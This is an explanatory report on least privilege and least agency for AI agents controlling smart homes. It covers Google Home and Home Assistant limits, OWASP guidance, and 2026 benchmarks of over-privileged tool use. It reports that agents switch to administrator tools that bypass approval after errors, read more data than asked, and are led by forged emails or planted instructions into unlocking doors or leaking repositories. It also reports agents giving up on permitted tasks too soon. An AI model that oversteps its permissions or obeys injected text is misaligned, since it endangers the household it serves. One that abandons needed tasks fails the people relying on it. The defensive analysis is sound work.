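Google doesn't let these agents unlock doors. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* adds that they also can't open garage doors or disarm alarms, while Constantin and Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* mention only the ban on unlocking. None of the three sources mentions a ban on locking. Google therefore seems to treat locking and unlocking differently, as the household's assignments do. An agent can still send a message proposing to unlock a door. Whether a fixed ban is justified depends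 on what else could open the door in an emergency.

In November 2026 Google began letting agents view, create and update automations such as "turn the heating down when everyone leaves", according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026). Google also added functions for reading and controlling more kinds of device, including thermostats and smoke and carbon monoxide alarms. Agents still can't take security-related actions, but it's unclear from the announcement whether these include silencing a smoke alarm.

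Automations call for more caution than single commands because one mistake can repeat every day. They are also harder for agents to get right, as the SMH-Bench simulations showed. A delay before they take effect would work well, since a new heating rule can usually wait until a resident has read it.

Agents can disable an automation but can't delete it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna*. This makes the change easy to reverse, but it doesn't limit the harm in the meantime. If an agent disables the rule that turns the heating on in a frost, the pipes may burst before anyone re-enables it.

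Google tells users that automations are only for convenience and warns them not to create any that could cause injury by failing to start or stop. It gives a similar warning about camera-triggered automations, which it says may take a minute or so to start. A household that follows this advice would store its minimum temperature setting in the thermostat itself, where neither an agent's mistake nor an internet failure can remove it.

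Automations can also extend the effects of an action that looks minor. Android Authority reports that Google Home automations can arm a security system, and Google (2026) now lets arming trigger other automations. If a resident has set the heating to go down whenever the alarm is armed, an agent that arms it by mistake will also turn down the heating. The software that decides whether the agent may arm the alarm needs information about both effects.

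### Locks, alarms and heating on other assistants

Google also limits its own assistant. It says in its help pages that the Gemini phone app can change a thermostat's mode but can't perform some actions on security devices, such as locks, gates and garage doors. Google doesn't list those actions. Since November, Gemini for Home, the version on speakers and displays, has also been more likely to ask a question such as "Which bedroom?" when several devices match a request. That should prevent some mistakes like the one in the SimuHome tests, where a model turned on a heat pump in the wrong room.

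Google's earlier rule allowed devices to unlock doors, but developers had to add a second verification of the user, Chrome Unboxed reported in 2021. Developers could let users turn this off, but Google's *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions* supplied a warning for developers to display. It also required safety certificates for riskier appliances, such as cookers.

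Amazon's Alexa has traditionally locked doors and armed alarms on a plain voice command, but required a spoken code to unlock or disarm them. Apple's Siri has traditionally required people to unlock their iPhone before it would unlock a door. Neither company normally applied such checks to thermostats, so these checks would not have stopped the agent that turned off the heating in a frost.

These rules were designed for a person speaking to a device, and they work less well for an agent. A spoken code keeps out a stranger who shouts through the letterbox. But if a resident gives the code to her agent so that it can let in the carer, a forged email may trick the agent into using it for somebody else, so the code no longer proves that a resident made the request.

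In the same month that it extended agents' access, Google also made unlocking easier for people by starting a public preview of digital house keys. These open compatible locks when someone taps an Android phone on the lock or, with some phones, approaches it. This is consistent with the ban on agents, because using a digital key confirms that a particular phone is at the door, while an agent's command gives no evidence of who is there.

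For ordinary apps from other companies, a Google Home manager can grant or withdraw access by type of device. Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* gives the example that a holiday-rental app has good reason to control locks, but a film-streaming app doesn't. The manager can therefore withhold access that an app doesn't need, but a permission for "locks" is too broad for an agent that should be able to lock the door but never unlock it.

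Home Assistant, an open-source system that many enthusiasts run on a computer at home, leaves far more to the owner. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes the sets of tools an outside agent can use. One, called Device control, covers only the devices the owner has exposed to voice assistants. Another lets the agent read everything and perform any action. By default the agent gets both, along with any sets that the owner's add-ons introduce later, although the connection requires an administrator's account.

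By default, an owner who connects an agent to ask about the temperature also gives it control of the lock and the alarm. The read-only option is off by default and applies only to the main connection address. Each set of tools also has its own address, which ignores the option. Choosing Device control and not exposing the lock gives much better protection, but the choice covers the whole device, so the agent can neither unlock the door nor lock it.

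The agent's own software may add a check. According to Home Assistant, Claude asks the user for permission before it calls any tool. This check is the same for a bedside lamp and the front door, and it depends on which agent the owner has connected. A household that wants narrower limits, whichever software the agent uses, needs another way to enforce them.

### A set of rules from the Home Assistant community

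Mesa-core is a free software library that fills some of this gap. A program that connects agents to Home Assistant sends the library a device and an action, and the library returns whether the action is allowed, needs the user's approval or is forbidden, with a reason. Its announcement, *Mesa-core*, describes four modes for each device: act freely, ask first, read only and never. By default, agents can control lights freely, locks and alarm panels are off limits, and agents must ask first for everything else.

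Owners can add rules for a device, a room or a category, and set limits such as capping speaker volume after ten at night or not opening the blinds before sunrise. A similar limit could keep the heating between 17 and 22 °C. Owners can also record whether an action is reversible and which automations it triggers, which would help with the alarm that turns down the heating. When rules conflict, the strictest one applies, and the library blocks anything it can't verify.

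These defaults are far safer than giving an agent every tool, but they don't fit the household's assignments well. The agent can't lock a door that someone has left open, and it has to ask before turning on the heating in a frost, when everyone may be asleep. An owner can loosen both settings. Applying the strictest rule also makes emergencies harder to handle, because a general rule that keeps the door shut would override an exception that opens it in a fire. The exception would have to work outside the agent's software, like the smoke sensor wired to the bolt.

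By the developer's own figures, ATM 2.0, the first program to use mesa-core, blocked every action on forbidden devices in a test, while programs without mesa-core blocked 10 to 16 per cent. A program that refused every command would also have scored 100 per cent, so judging the result also requires knowing how many legitimate requests got through.

### What residents want

People's preferences also vary by action. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (He et al., 2018) reports an online survey of 425 people about who should be able to use which functions of a smart home. The answers differed sharply between functions of the same device, and between people such as a spouse, a child and a babysitter. Many respondents also wanted access to depend on circumstances, including the time of day and where people were. The paper concludes that access should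 be set for each capability, or thing a device can do, rather than for the whole device.

This supports separate permissions for locking and unlocking, rather than one permission for the whole lock. But the survey was about people, and residents may feel differently about an agent. A babysitter can also be persuaded to open the door, but a stranger could manipulate an agent through an email that the residents never see.

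*Tariff Agent* (2016), a field study that predates current agents, looked more directly at how much automation people choose. Alan and colleagues gave households software that could switch their electricity tariff. Households could let it only make suggestions, act partly on its own or act fully on its own, and could change the setting at any time. The adjustable setting helped keep people engaged with the system despite its mistakes, and users tended to take responsibility for bad results when they had chosen how much to delegate.

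A poor tariff costs a few pounds, so the study is better evidence about heating than about locks. The willingness to take responsibility is also less reassuring in a shared house. An owner who lets the agent open the door without approval may accept the blame for a burglary, but a lodger could still have her laptop stolen.

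## How is an agent held to the minimum a task requires?

Choosing a setting for each action, such as "propose" for the front door, only helps if something enforces it. Engineers enforce such limits with rules that are older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for controlling what people and programs can do on a shared computer, three of which apply directly to a household's agent. Least privilege means every program and user gets only the permissions its job needs. Safe defaults mean the system refuses a request unless a rule allows it. Complete mediation means the system checks every request, including repeats of one it has already allowed.

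Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline whose booking clerks can make and cancel reservations but can't print passenger lists. A police request for a list therefore has to go to the right level of management.

Safe defaults matter most when a home changes. A household that lists what its agent may not touch will probably include the front door and the alarm. If it later buys a motorised garage door, the agent can open it until someone adds it to the list. With a list of what the agent may touch, the new door stays off limits until someone permits it. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* describes this second approach as basing access on "permission rather than exclusion".

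*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the same principle with a shop's emergency exit, which doesn't let outsiders in and which people inside may use only in an emergency. The restrictions on the door keep outsiders out and still let people escape, but it would be unsafe for a boiler to reject an agent's command to turn on in a frost. This is another reason to store a minimum temperature in the thermostat itself.

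### OWASP's remedies for one request

Suppose a resident leaves for a weekend in January and tells the agent to "keep the house warm until I return". A developer could apply OWASP's remedies for excessive agency to this request in the order OWASP lists them.

The developer should start by removing tools that the task doesn't need. The agent has to read the indoor temperature, set the heating and find out when the resident is back. It doesn't need the lock, the alarm or the family's email. Removing email access also prevents attackers from misleading the agent with forged emails.

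The remaining tools should do no more than the task requires. A heating company's standard tool might also change the weekly schedule and the hot water, which the resident didn't mention. To check whether she is home, the agent could use a function that returns only yes or no instead of her phone's full location history.

OWASP also advises against open-ended tools. If an application needs to write to a file, a tool that only writes files is safer than one that runs any operating-system command, which can do almost anything else as well. In a house, the tool to avoid is one that sends any command to any device.

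Developers don't always choose the narrow option. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, connected agents to Home Assistant. Instead of its interface for language models, which excluded all administrative tasks, they used a broader one that also manages automations and connections to other services. They still limited the agent by writing each tool by hand, giving it a temporary token that a user could revoke, withholding the operating system and network settings, and keeping critical devices out of the test home. When they asked the agent to reach the withheld parts, it tried with the tools it had and failed.

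Broad access is most useful for repairs, such as recovering a failed automation, but the agents did worst on those tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez scored the models on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary commands. The best average was about 90 out of 100 for requests involving several devices, but 49 on a small set of 25 failures and emergencies. A household that grants administrative access for repairs would take on more risk for less reliable help.

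OWASP also recommends limiting an agent's permissions and having the receiving service enforce those limits. In its example, an agent that recommends products can read a shop's product table but can't change it or see any other table. For the weekend away, the heating company's server could accept only temperatures from 17 to 22 °C from the agent's account. Removing the "off" function from the agent's tool isn't enough if the login behind the tool can still turn off the boiler.

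The agent should also act under the identity of the person it is working for. Android Developers explains that the agent then can't do anything the user couldn't do. If a lodger asks for a warm house, for example, the agent should be able to heat the lodger's room but not the landlord's. This gives little protection when the user is the owner, who can do everything, so OWASP combines it with the narrowest possible scope and suggests OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account.

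High-impact actions need a person's approval. While the resident is away, these might include heating a room above 22 °C or turning off the heating before she is back. OWASP says developers can put the approval step in the agent's tool or in the system that receives the command. The receiving system is the better place, because a second tool that controls the same boiler would bypass a check in the first. Approval protects the house only if the resident carefully considers what she approves.

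Finally, the receiving system should decide whether to allow each action, instead of leaving that to the model, a principle called complete mediation. If the heating company's server checked the agent's authority only at login on Friday, the agent could still change the temperature on Monday, after the resident had returned and the task was over. OWASP also recommends checking what goes into and comes out of the model. Such a check would catch a temperature of 215 degrees, but probably not a plausible false message that the resident is already home.

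### Preventing damage and limiting it

OWASP lists logging and rate limits on an agent's actions among the measures that only reduce damage. How much a log helps depends on how quickly the harm builds up. A house usually takes hours to cool, so an alert sent as soon as the heating goes off could give a neighbour time to turn it back on before the pipes freeze. But an alert that the front door has opened may arrive when a burglar is already inside, too late to do much about the theft.

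Rate limits give people more time to notice a problem, but they can also delay a correction. Suppose the heating accepts one change an hour, and the agent wrongly turns it off at two in the morning. If the agent detects the mistake at ten past, it still has to wait until three to turn the heating back on. The developer should exempt commands that restore the minimum temperature, since these do little harm even if the agent repeats them.

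### What least agency adds

OWASP published a separate list for agentic applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but needed to examine the security of agents in more depth. The list introduced least agency, which the security company Aikido summarises as granting agents only the minimum autonomy required for "safe, bounded tasks". Auth0, which sells login software, says agents have added a new variable, autonomy, to least privilege.

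OWASP had already named excessive autonomy as a root cause, and its remedy was to have a person approve actions one at a time. But an agent can also do damage through a series of small, permitted actions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* points out that a system can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list risks that include agents using legitimate tools destructively and false signals spreading through a chain of automated steps.

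Suppose the resident falls ill on her weekend away and spends two months in hospital. The agent keeps the empty house at 21 °C the whole time, as she asked. It has only the heating tool, its account lets it set only temperatures from 17 to 22 °C, and no single adjustment is important enough to ask her about. If the heating costs $8 a day, the bill still comes to about $480.

Checking only for least privilege wouldn't have revealed a problem, but least agency would limit how long the agent may continue without hearing from anyone. The agent could keep the house warm until Monday, then lower the temperature to 17 °C and ask the resident what to do. The same reasoning applies to what an agent remembers. A stored note that she likes the house warm while she is away shouldn't authorise the agent to heat it during her next trip.

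Aikido's short definition doesn't cover how to weigh the harm caused when an agent stops taking a needed action. If the agent's authority over the heating ended on Monday and the boiler went off, the pipes could freeze on Tuesday. An expiry date on the agent's authority is safe only if the house falls back to a safe state, which for the heating means a minimum temperature.

### Permissions that are too coarse

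A developer can follow least privilege only if the platform offers narrow enough permissions. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) analysed the source code of 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings, a platform for which outside developers write apps that control home devices. It found that more than 55 per cent of the apps had access to device functions they didn't use, because the platform's permissions were too coarse. For example, an app that locks the door at night needs only the lock command, but the permission for locks also let it unlock the door.

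SmartThings also gave an app full access to a device even if the app had asked for only some of the device's functions. As a result, 42 per cent of the apps received capabilities they had neither requested nor used. The researchers demonstrated four attacks that exploited the platform's design flaws. The attacks planted a new door code, stole existing codes, switched off the home's vacation mode and set off a false fire alarm.

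The figures describe what the apps could have done, whether or not they did it, and SmartThings has changed since 2016. But the study shows why careful developers can't solve the problem on their own. A developer whose app only needed to lock doors at night had to accept the power to unlock them too, or give up the app. An agent's developer faces the same choice when a permission covers "locks" as a whole, as does the one that a Google Home manager can grant to ordinary apps.

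Excess permissions are common outside the home too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, that found 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows had more permissions than they needed.

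Parkinson and colleagues' main example is a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with an older, broad type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools. According to one report, a malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. The researchers note that a token limited to reading one project would have prevented this.

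### When nobody knows the minimum in advance

A narrow token would have stopped that attack, but it would also fail if the user's next task were to repair code, which requires permission to make changes. Parkinson and colleagues argue that the authority an agent needs differs between tasks and can change during a task as new subgoals come up.

An agent told each weekend to "keep the house warm until I return" usually needs to control only the heating. If the boiler breaks down, the agent may also need to switch on an electric heater, check whether the back door is open if the living room keeps getting colder, and unlock the front door for a plumber. Permissions that cover all these possibilities would include the front door every weekend, for the sake of a breakdown that happens once in several years. Permissions for the heating alone would leave the agent unable to respond when the boiler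 fails. Changing permissions while a program runs is possible, but Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that it adds much complexity, particularly when the program itself requests the change.

One proposed solution is to show an agent a risky tool only when the agent needs it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes software that sits between the agent and its tools and works out which tool the task requires next. The software makes harmless tools available when they are useful, but it makes a risky tool available only if the next step needs it and a trusted source has confirmed a specific fact, such as that the user has approved a payment. If no trusted source can confirm the fact, the software keeps the tool hidden and asks a person for help.

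The software also prefers safer plans. It scores each plan by

number of steps + λ × total risk

where a harmless step has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or outwardly visible action 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how heavily risk counts, and the lowest score wins. Suppose the agent wants to know whether an open back door is letting out the heat. It could read the door sensor, look at the camera and ask a neighbour, which takes three harmless steps and scores 3. Or it could work the bolt and see whether it catches, which takes one high-risk step and scores 1 + 4λ. The software chooses the longer plan when λ is above 0.5. Below that, it chooses the bolt, and the agent gets stuck if nobody can authorise it.

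Iyer and Babu tested the method on simulated office tasks with a library of 100 tools. They programmed an agent to obey any planted instruction whose tool it could see. With every tool visible, all the planted instructions succeeded. When the agent saw only the tools its next step called for, 25 per cent succeeded. Adding the authorization check reduced this to zero, and seven commercial and open models showed the same fall from 25 per cent to zero.

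An agent can't call a tool that isn't there, so the zero is less impressive than it sounds. The more informative result is that the agent still completed every task with λ at 2. With λ at 0.5, it failed half the tasks that required authorization, so a badly chosen setting can make the method far too strict.

The protection also depends on where the confirmation comes from. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the defence fails if a forged email can establish that "the plumber is expected", because the agent then gets the unlock tool. The method also doesn't prevent misuse after a proper authorization, since an agent given the tool to let in the plumber can still open the door to someone else.

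Parkinson and colleagues propose a different method, which charges the agent for extra permissions. The agent starts with a small set of permissions, such as reading temperatures, and can request more within limits set by its owner. For as long as it holds an extra permission, it pays from a budget that refills over time. The permission expires automatically. Because the agent can see the prices while planning, it can choose a cheaper plan or give back a permission it no longer needs.

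The price depends on the power of the permission. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for changing something and 9 for administration, such as deciding who else gets access. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by a factor of

1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. Their main forbidden combination has three parts, which are text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to contact outsiders or change something. An agent with one part pays 1.5 times the basic price, and one with two parts pays three times. It can't buy the third at any price.

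This rule would work well for the door but badly for the heating. An agent that had read the family's email and the alarm's history would already have two of the three parts, because outsiders can write the emails and the history shows when nobody is home. It could then no longer get permission to open the door. But changing the thermostat is also a change, so the rule, applied literally, would stop the agent from turning on the heating in a frost. These restrictions would last until the system discarded everything the agent had read. The household would have to exempt small heating changes, and to do that it would have to decide how bad each mistake would be.

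Pricing access to information goes back at least to 2004, when a report for the US intelligence community proposed giving staff risk tokens to spend. Later versions for office workers relied on people saving their budgets to avoid an audit. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an AI agent, so Parkinson and colleagues leave enforcement to a separate system that issues the permissions. They haven't tested their proposal, and it isn't known whether a model would use the prices sensibly.

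### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, for example "don't open the door unless a resident is home". *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules like this with a check in ordinary software. A language model controlled a simulated front-door lock and received requests from another agent to unlock it. Some requests included a false assurance, such as that someone had confirmed a resident was home. The experiment used six configurations of open models small enough to run on a local workstation.

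| Where the limit is | Unauthorized requests carried out |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 87% |
| One line in the instructions | 91% |
| The full rules in the instructions, with a tool for checking the home's state | 25% |
| A second model that checks each request | 18% |
| Ordinary software outside the model | 0% |

The one-line rule to confirm that the resident was home didn't help. Nothing made the model check before it acted. The full rules helped a great deal, but the model still granted a quarter of the requests they forbade. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly wrote that safeguards people can deliberately bypass are useful against mistakes but have little value as protection. A written rule may stop an agent from opening the door by mistake, but a burglar can keep rewording his request until one version works.

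The software check never reads the message, so the message's wording can't affect the decision. To open the front door, the check requires a current authorization that covers this agent and this action, and evidence less than 30 seconds old from a phone, camera or button that a resident is present. It refuses every request when the home is in vacation or lockdown mode. If any of this information is missing, the door stays shut.

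In a separate test of five sets of rules, the software allowed all 150 permitted requests and none of the 682 forbidden ones. Each decision took about a thousandth of a second. Larger models might follow written rules more reliably than the models tested, but they would still base their decisions on text that an attacker can write.

A perfect score means only that the software applied its rules correctly, and the rules themselves may be bad. The software would keep the door shut in a fire if the presence sensor had failed. Zhan and colleagues also assume that attackers can't forge sensor readings. Language models can still help write the rules. The models in the test translated written rules into a form the software could use, and 28 of 30 translations passed an automatic check on the first attempt. The other two passed after one round of feedback. A mistake in a translation does no harm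 if somebody finds it before the lock starts using the rules.

In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, which is meant to extend its guidance towards enforcing limits while an agent is running.

### What laws and guidance require

Most official advice on limiting agents is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding law. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight, which must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Like a consequence-weighted limit, this ties autonomy to consequences, but the Article gives no method for calculating a limit. The duty applies only once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect.

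An ordinary household agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. A system can qualify if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the supply of gas, heating and electricity. That wording suggests networks that serve a town rather than one family's thermostat. A system can also qualify if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment before sale. This might cover software that controls the flame in a gas boiler, but probably not an agent that only sets the boiler's target temperature to 20 °C. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal purposes from the duties of a deployer, though a landlord who runs an agent for tenants probably couldn't rely on this.

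Household agents can fall outside Article 14 even when a mistake could do serious harm, because classification under the law depends on the product and its intended use, not on the circumstances of each action.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is voluntary but closer to the household's problem. It advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before using it, including whether it can change data or only read it and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It then advises them to limit the agent's tools and autonomy and decide when a person must approve its actions. By that test, opening the front door would need approval because nobody can reverse a burglary. The framework is for organisations, so a family would benefit only if the maker of its agent followed it.

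The industrial guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is also voluntary. It advises against using language models for safety decisions, a limit based on consequences but not on any calculation of them. Android Developers tells app developers to always get explicit approval for important or risky actions, such as making purchases, deleting data and changing critical settings. Like OWASP, it gives examples of such actions but no test for identifying them.

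OpenAI and Anthropic have also published documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the side effects they may cause and when they should stop and ask. It calls for more caution when a misunderstanding could cause irreversible harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude advises particular care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

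Both documents make a model's autonomy depend on the consequences of its actions, but they bind nobody outside the companies. They shape what the model chooses to do and don't restrict which commands a lock or a boiler will accept.

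## Do AI agents keep to the minimum on their own?

An agent with limited permissions still has choices. If it is allowed to use both an ordinary thermostat tool and an administrator tool, it decides which one to call and how much of the household's data to read before answering a question. Experiments published in 2026 found that agents often use more powerful tools or read more data than they need, especially after an error or when a request is vague. Instructions and training both reduce this, but neither does so reliably.

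### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in areas such as coding, healthcare and infrastructure. Each task comes with six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three have ordinary permissions, and three are high-privilege tools with powers the agent never needs, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step.

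The agent gets five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The high-privilege tools work the first time. The agent fails a task if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models failed more than 30 per cent of the tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B failed 64.9 per cent, while GPT-5.2 failed 9.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 2.6 per cent. Most models were more likely to use administrator access or bypass a safeguard than to change accounts or systems beyond those the task required.

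Errors caused many of the failures. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 tasks after trying two.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and confirmed that errors make agents more likely to use high-privilege tools. Qwen3-8B used one in 8.1 per cent of tasks when every tool worked on the first try, and in 70.4 per cent when the ordinary tools failed first.

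They also found that the original measure misses many cases. An agent passes if it tries each ordinary tool once, gets three temporary errors and then uses an administrator tool, even though retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. Kimi K2.5 failed 18.0 per cent of tasks by the original measure, but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3 per cent.

Failure rates depend on how researchers run the test. Llama-3.1-8B failed 55.9 per cent of tasks in the original study and 12.9 per cent in the second. The five larger models that both studies tested ranked in the same order, so that order is better established than any single rate.

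### When the thermostat fails once

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool is momentarily unreachable and returns an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying or using either of its two other ordinary tools, the agent calls an administrator tool that forces the enrolment through and skips the usual checks.

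Suppose a resident asks for 20 °C and the heating company's server is briefly unreachable. The agent could try again a minute later, but instead it calls an administrator tool that writes the temperature straight to the boiler's controller, bypassing the household's limit of 17 to 22 °C. The house reaches 20 °C and the resident notices nothing wrong. But if the agent had written 200 by mistake, the limit would not have stopped it.

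An agent can also give up too soon. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. It completed only 19.9 per cent of the tasks. That caution would be welcome in an agent that controls the front door, but it would leave the heating off on a freezing night. Trying the thermostat a second time would avoid both giving up too soon and using a more powerful tool than necessary.

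Sometimes the administrator tool is the right choice. If the ordinary tool still doesn't work after several hours of hard frost, bypassing it may prevent a burst pipe. ToolPrivBench doesn't test such cases, because its ordinary tools always work on the second call. A good score therefore doesn't show that an agent will use a more powerful tool when it should.

### Ordinary requests with no errors

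Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, looked for the same tendency in requests about email, online shopping and files, without any simulated errors. Their agents worked through skills, which here means written instructions that describe a kind of task and what the agent may do to complete it. The skills and tools had five levels of privilege:

- observing, such as counting unread emails
- reading content
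- making changes that someone can reverse
- taking a single action that nobody can reverse
- acting in bulk or as an administrator

The models didn't see these levels. In the first test, they chose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests, and the right answer was the least powerful skill that would do the job. In the second, they received a suitable skill, including its written limits, and chose from at least 56 tools for each of 1,543 requests. By design, the prompts didn't mention least privilege.

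A model failed a request if it chose more than the request needed or gave no usable answer. The ten models failed 35.5 to 52.7 per cent of requests in the first test and 45.2 to 66.6 per cent in the second. GPT-5.5 failed 51.2 per cent of requests in the first test, but it chose too powerful a skill in only about 30.5 per cent and gave no usable answer in the rest of its failures.

The wording of the request had a large effect:

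| Test | Kind of request | Failures across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill | The wording makes the necessary authority clear | 3–17% |
| Choosing a skill | The wording suggests full control | 18–41% |
| Choosing a skill | The verb has several meanings | 33–62% |
| Choosing a skill | The wording sounds broader than the task | 75–87% |
| Choosing tools | The right tools are straightforward | 5–51% |
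| Choosing tools | The request mentions several targets | 12–68% |
| Choosing tools | The request is close to the skill's limit | 71–96% |
| Choosing tools | A more powerful tool needs fewer details | 75–98% |

The last row describes a common situation. To count the messages in one folder, an agent had to name the folder and the account, while a tool that summarised the whole inbox needed no details. A home system could easily have the same problem if reading one thermostat requires naming the room and the device, but reading the whole house takes a single command.

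But FORTIS probably overstates the problem. Some of its descriptions included praise for the convenience of the powerful skills and listed the limitations of the weaker ones, whereas Yang and colleagues removed wording that favoured either kind of tool. The second test also counts any tool outside the minimum set as excess, even one with no more power than the right tool. In online shopping, none of the ten models chose exactly the right tools for more than 2.2 per cent of requests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the tools, but scores this low across all the models may mean that the answer key is too narrow.

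They also conclude that models almost never fail by being too cautious, but their failure rate leaves out answers that were cautious and incomplete. Subtracting the other categories shows that Claude Opus 4.7 gave such an answer to about 27 per cent of the requests in the second test. In a house, for example, a model might check the temperature but never turn on the heating.

### Reading more than the request requires

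An agent can also go too far by reading data that nobody asked about. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and smart homes. Each area had six tools. The smart-home tools only read data, such as the camera feed, the energy use and the log of who had opened the door. For each request, annotators determined the smallest set of tools that its literal wording required.

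On average, the seven models called 1.72 times as many tools as they needed, or about 0.7 extra calls per request. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had the highest ratio, at 2.39, and the older DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest, at 1.18. But DeepSeek-v3 also missed a fifth of the tools it needed, so its low ratio doesn't simply reflect more careful tool use.

Smart homes had the highest ratio of the eight areas, at 2.37. When a user asked "What's happening at home?", one agent called five tools, though the answer key required only the camera feed. Many residents would probably want more than the camera feed, so some of this excess reflects the strict standard.

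Each request had precise, moderate and vague versions that required the same tools. The models called almost no unnecessary tools for the precise versions, but for the vague ones they called 2.7 times as many tools as they needed. A resident who asks "is the back door locked?" therefore reveals less to the agent than one who asks "is everything all right?"

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of available tools from 4 to 48. The ratio rose to 1.97 with 24 tools and then levelled off, at 2.00 with 36, but most of the added tools were unrelated to the request. When they added tools from the same area and tested two models on the moderate and vague requests, the ratio was 3.60 with 10 tools and about 4.2 with 15 or 20. Connecting a lawnmower to a home agent should therefore matter less than connecting several more cameras and door sensors.

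### Why would an agent call tools it doesn't need?

Zhang and colleagues explain these results with a model from decision theory. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that it needs a tool. If it leaves out a tool it needs, it suffers an omission cost, c⁻. If it calls one it doesn't need, it suffers a cost for the unnecessary call, c⁺. The agent should call the tool when the expected cost of leaving it out, θc⁻, is greater than the expected cost of calling it, (1 − θ)c⁺, which means when

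θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

This is the same rule as the household's limit for acting when nobody can answer, where c⁺ is the loss from a wrong action and c⁻ is the gain from a right one. If the two are equal, the agent calls any tool it estimates is more than 50 per cent likely to be necessary. If missing a necessary call does nine times as much harm as making an unnecessary one, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Training that penalises unfinished tasks much more than unnecessary calls would produce an agent that calls many tools just in case.

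The model also predicts the number of unnecessary calls. With n tools available and k of them necessary, the expected number is

(n − k) × the share of unnecessary tools whose θ is above the threshold

For example, if an agent has six tools and needs one, and a fifth of the other five seem relevant enough to call, it will make one unnecessary call on average. A vague request raises that share because more tools seem relevant. Adding a lawnmower tool when the question is about the camera increases the number of tools but lowers the share, because the lawnmower seems irrelevant.

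The results fit these predictions, and also the prediction that the excess should stay about the same when researchers change the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. But a simpler explanation, that agents call tools whose descriptions resemble the request, would fit most of the results just as well without assuming that the two costs differ. The tools that agents called unnecessarily resembled the request more than the tools they didn't call, and this similarity was the only significant predictor of an unnecessary call in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

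Zhang and colleagues call their model interpretive. They didn't measure the costs that the agents implicitly used, and none of their experiments changed how a model was trained. The claim that ordinary training lowers the threshold is plausible but untested.

### Labels and instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson and colleagues, three of whom also proposed charging agents for extra permissions, added a label to every tool description in ToolPrivBench. Each label gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The agent was not charged this cost and could ignore the label. In other runs, they told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after an error, to retry at the same privilege level before trying a higher one.

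Labels alone halved the rate at which Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool too early, from 38.4 to 19.1 per cent. The instruction reduced it to 9.9 per cent, and the two together reduced it to 2.9 per cent. However, labels alone often only delayed the problem. The agent tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the administrator tool anyway. A better measure is how many tasks the agent finished without using any high-privilege tool:

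| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
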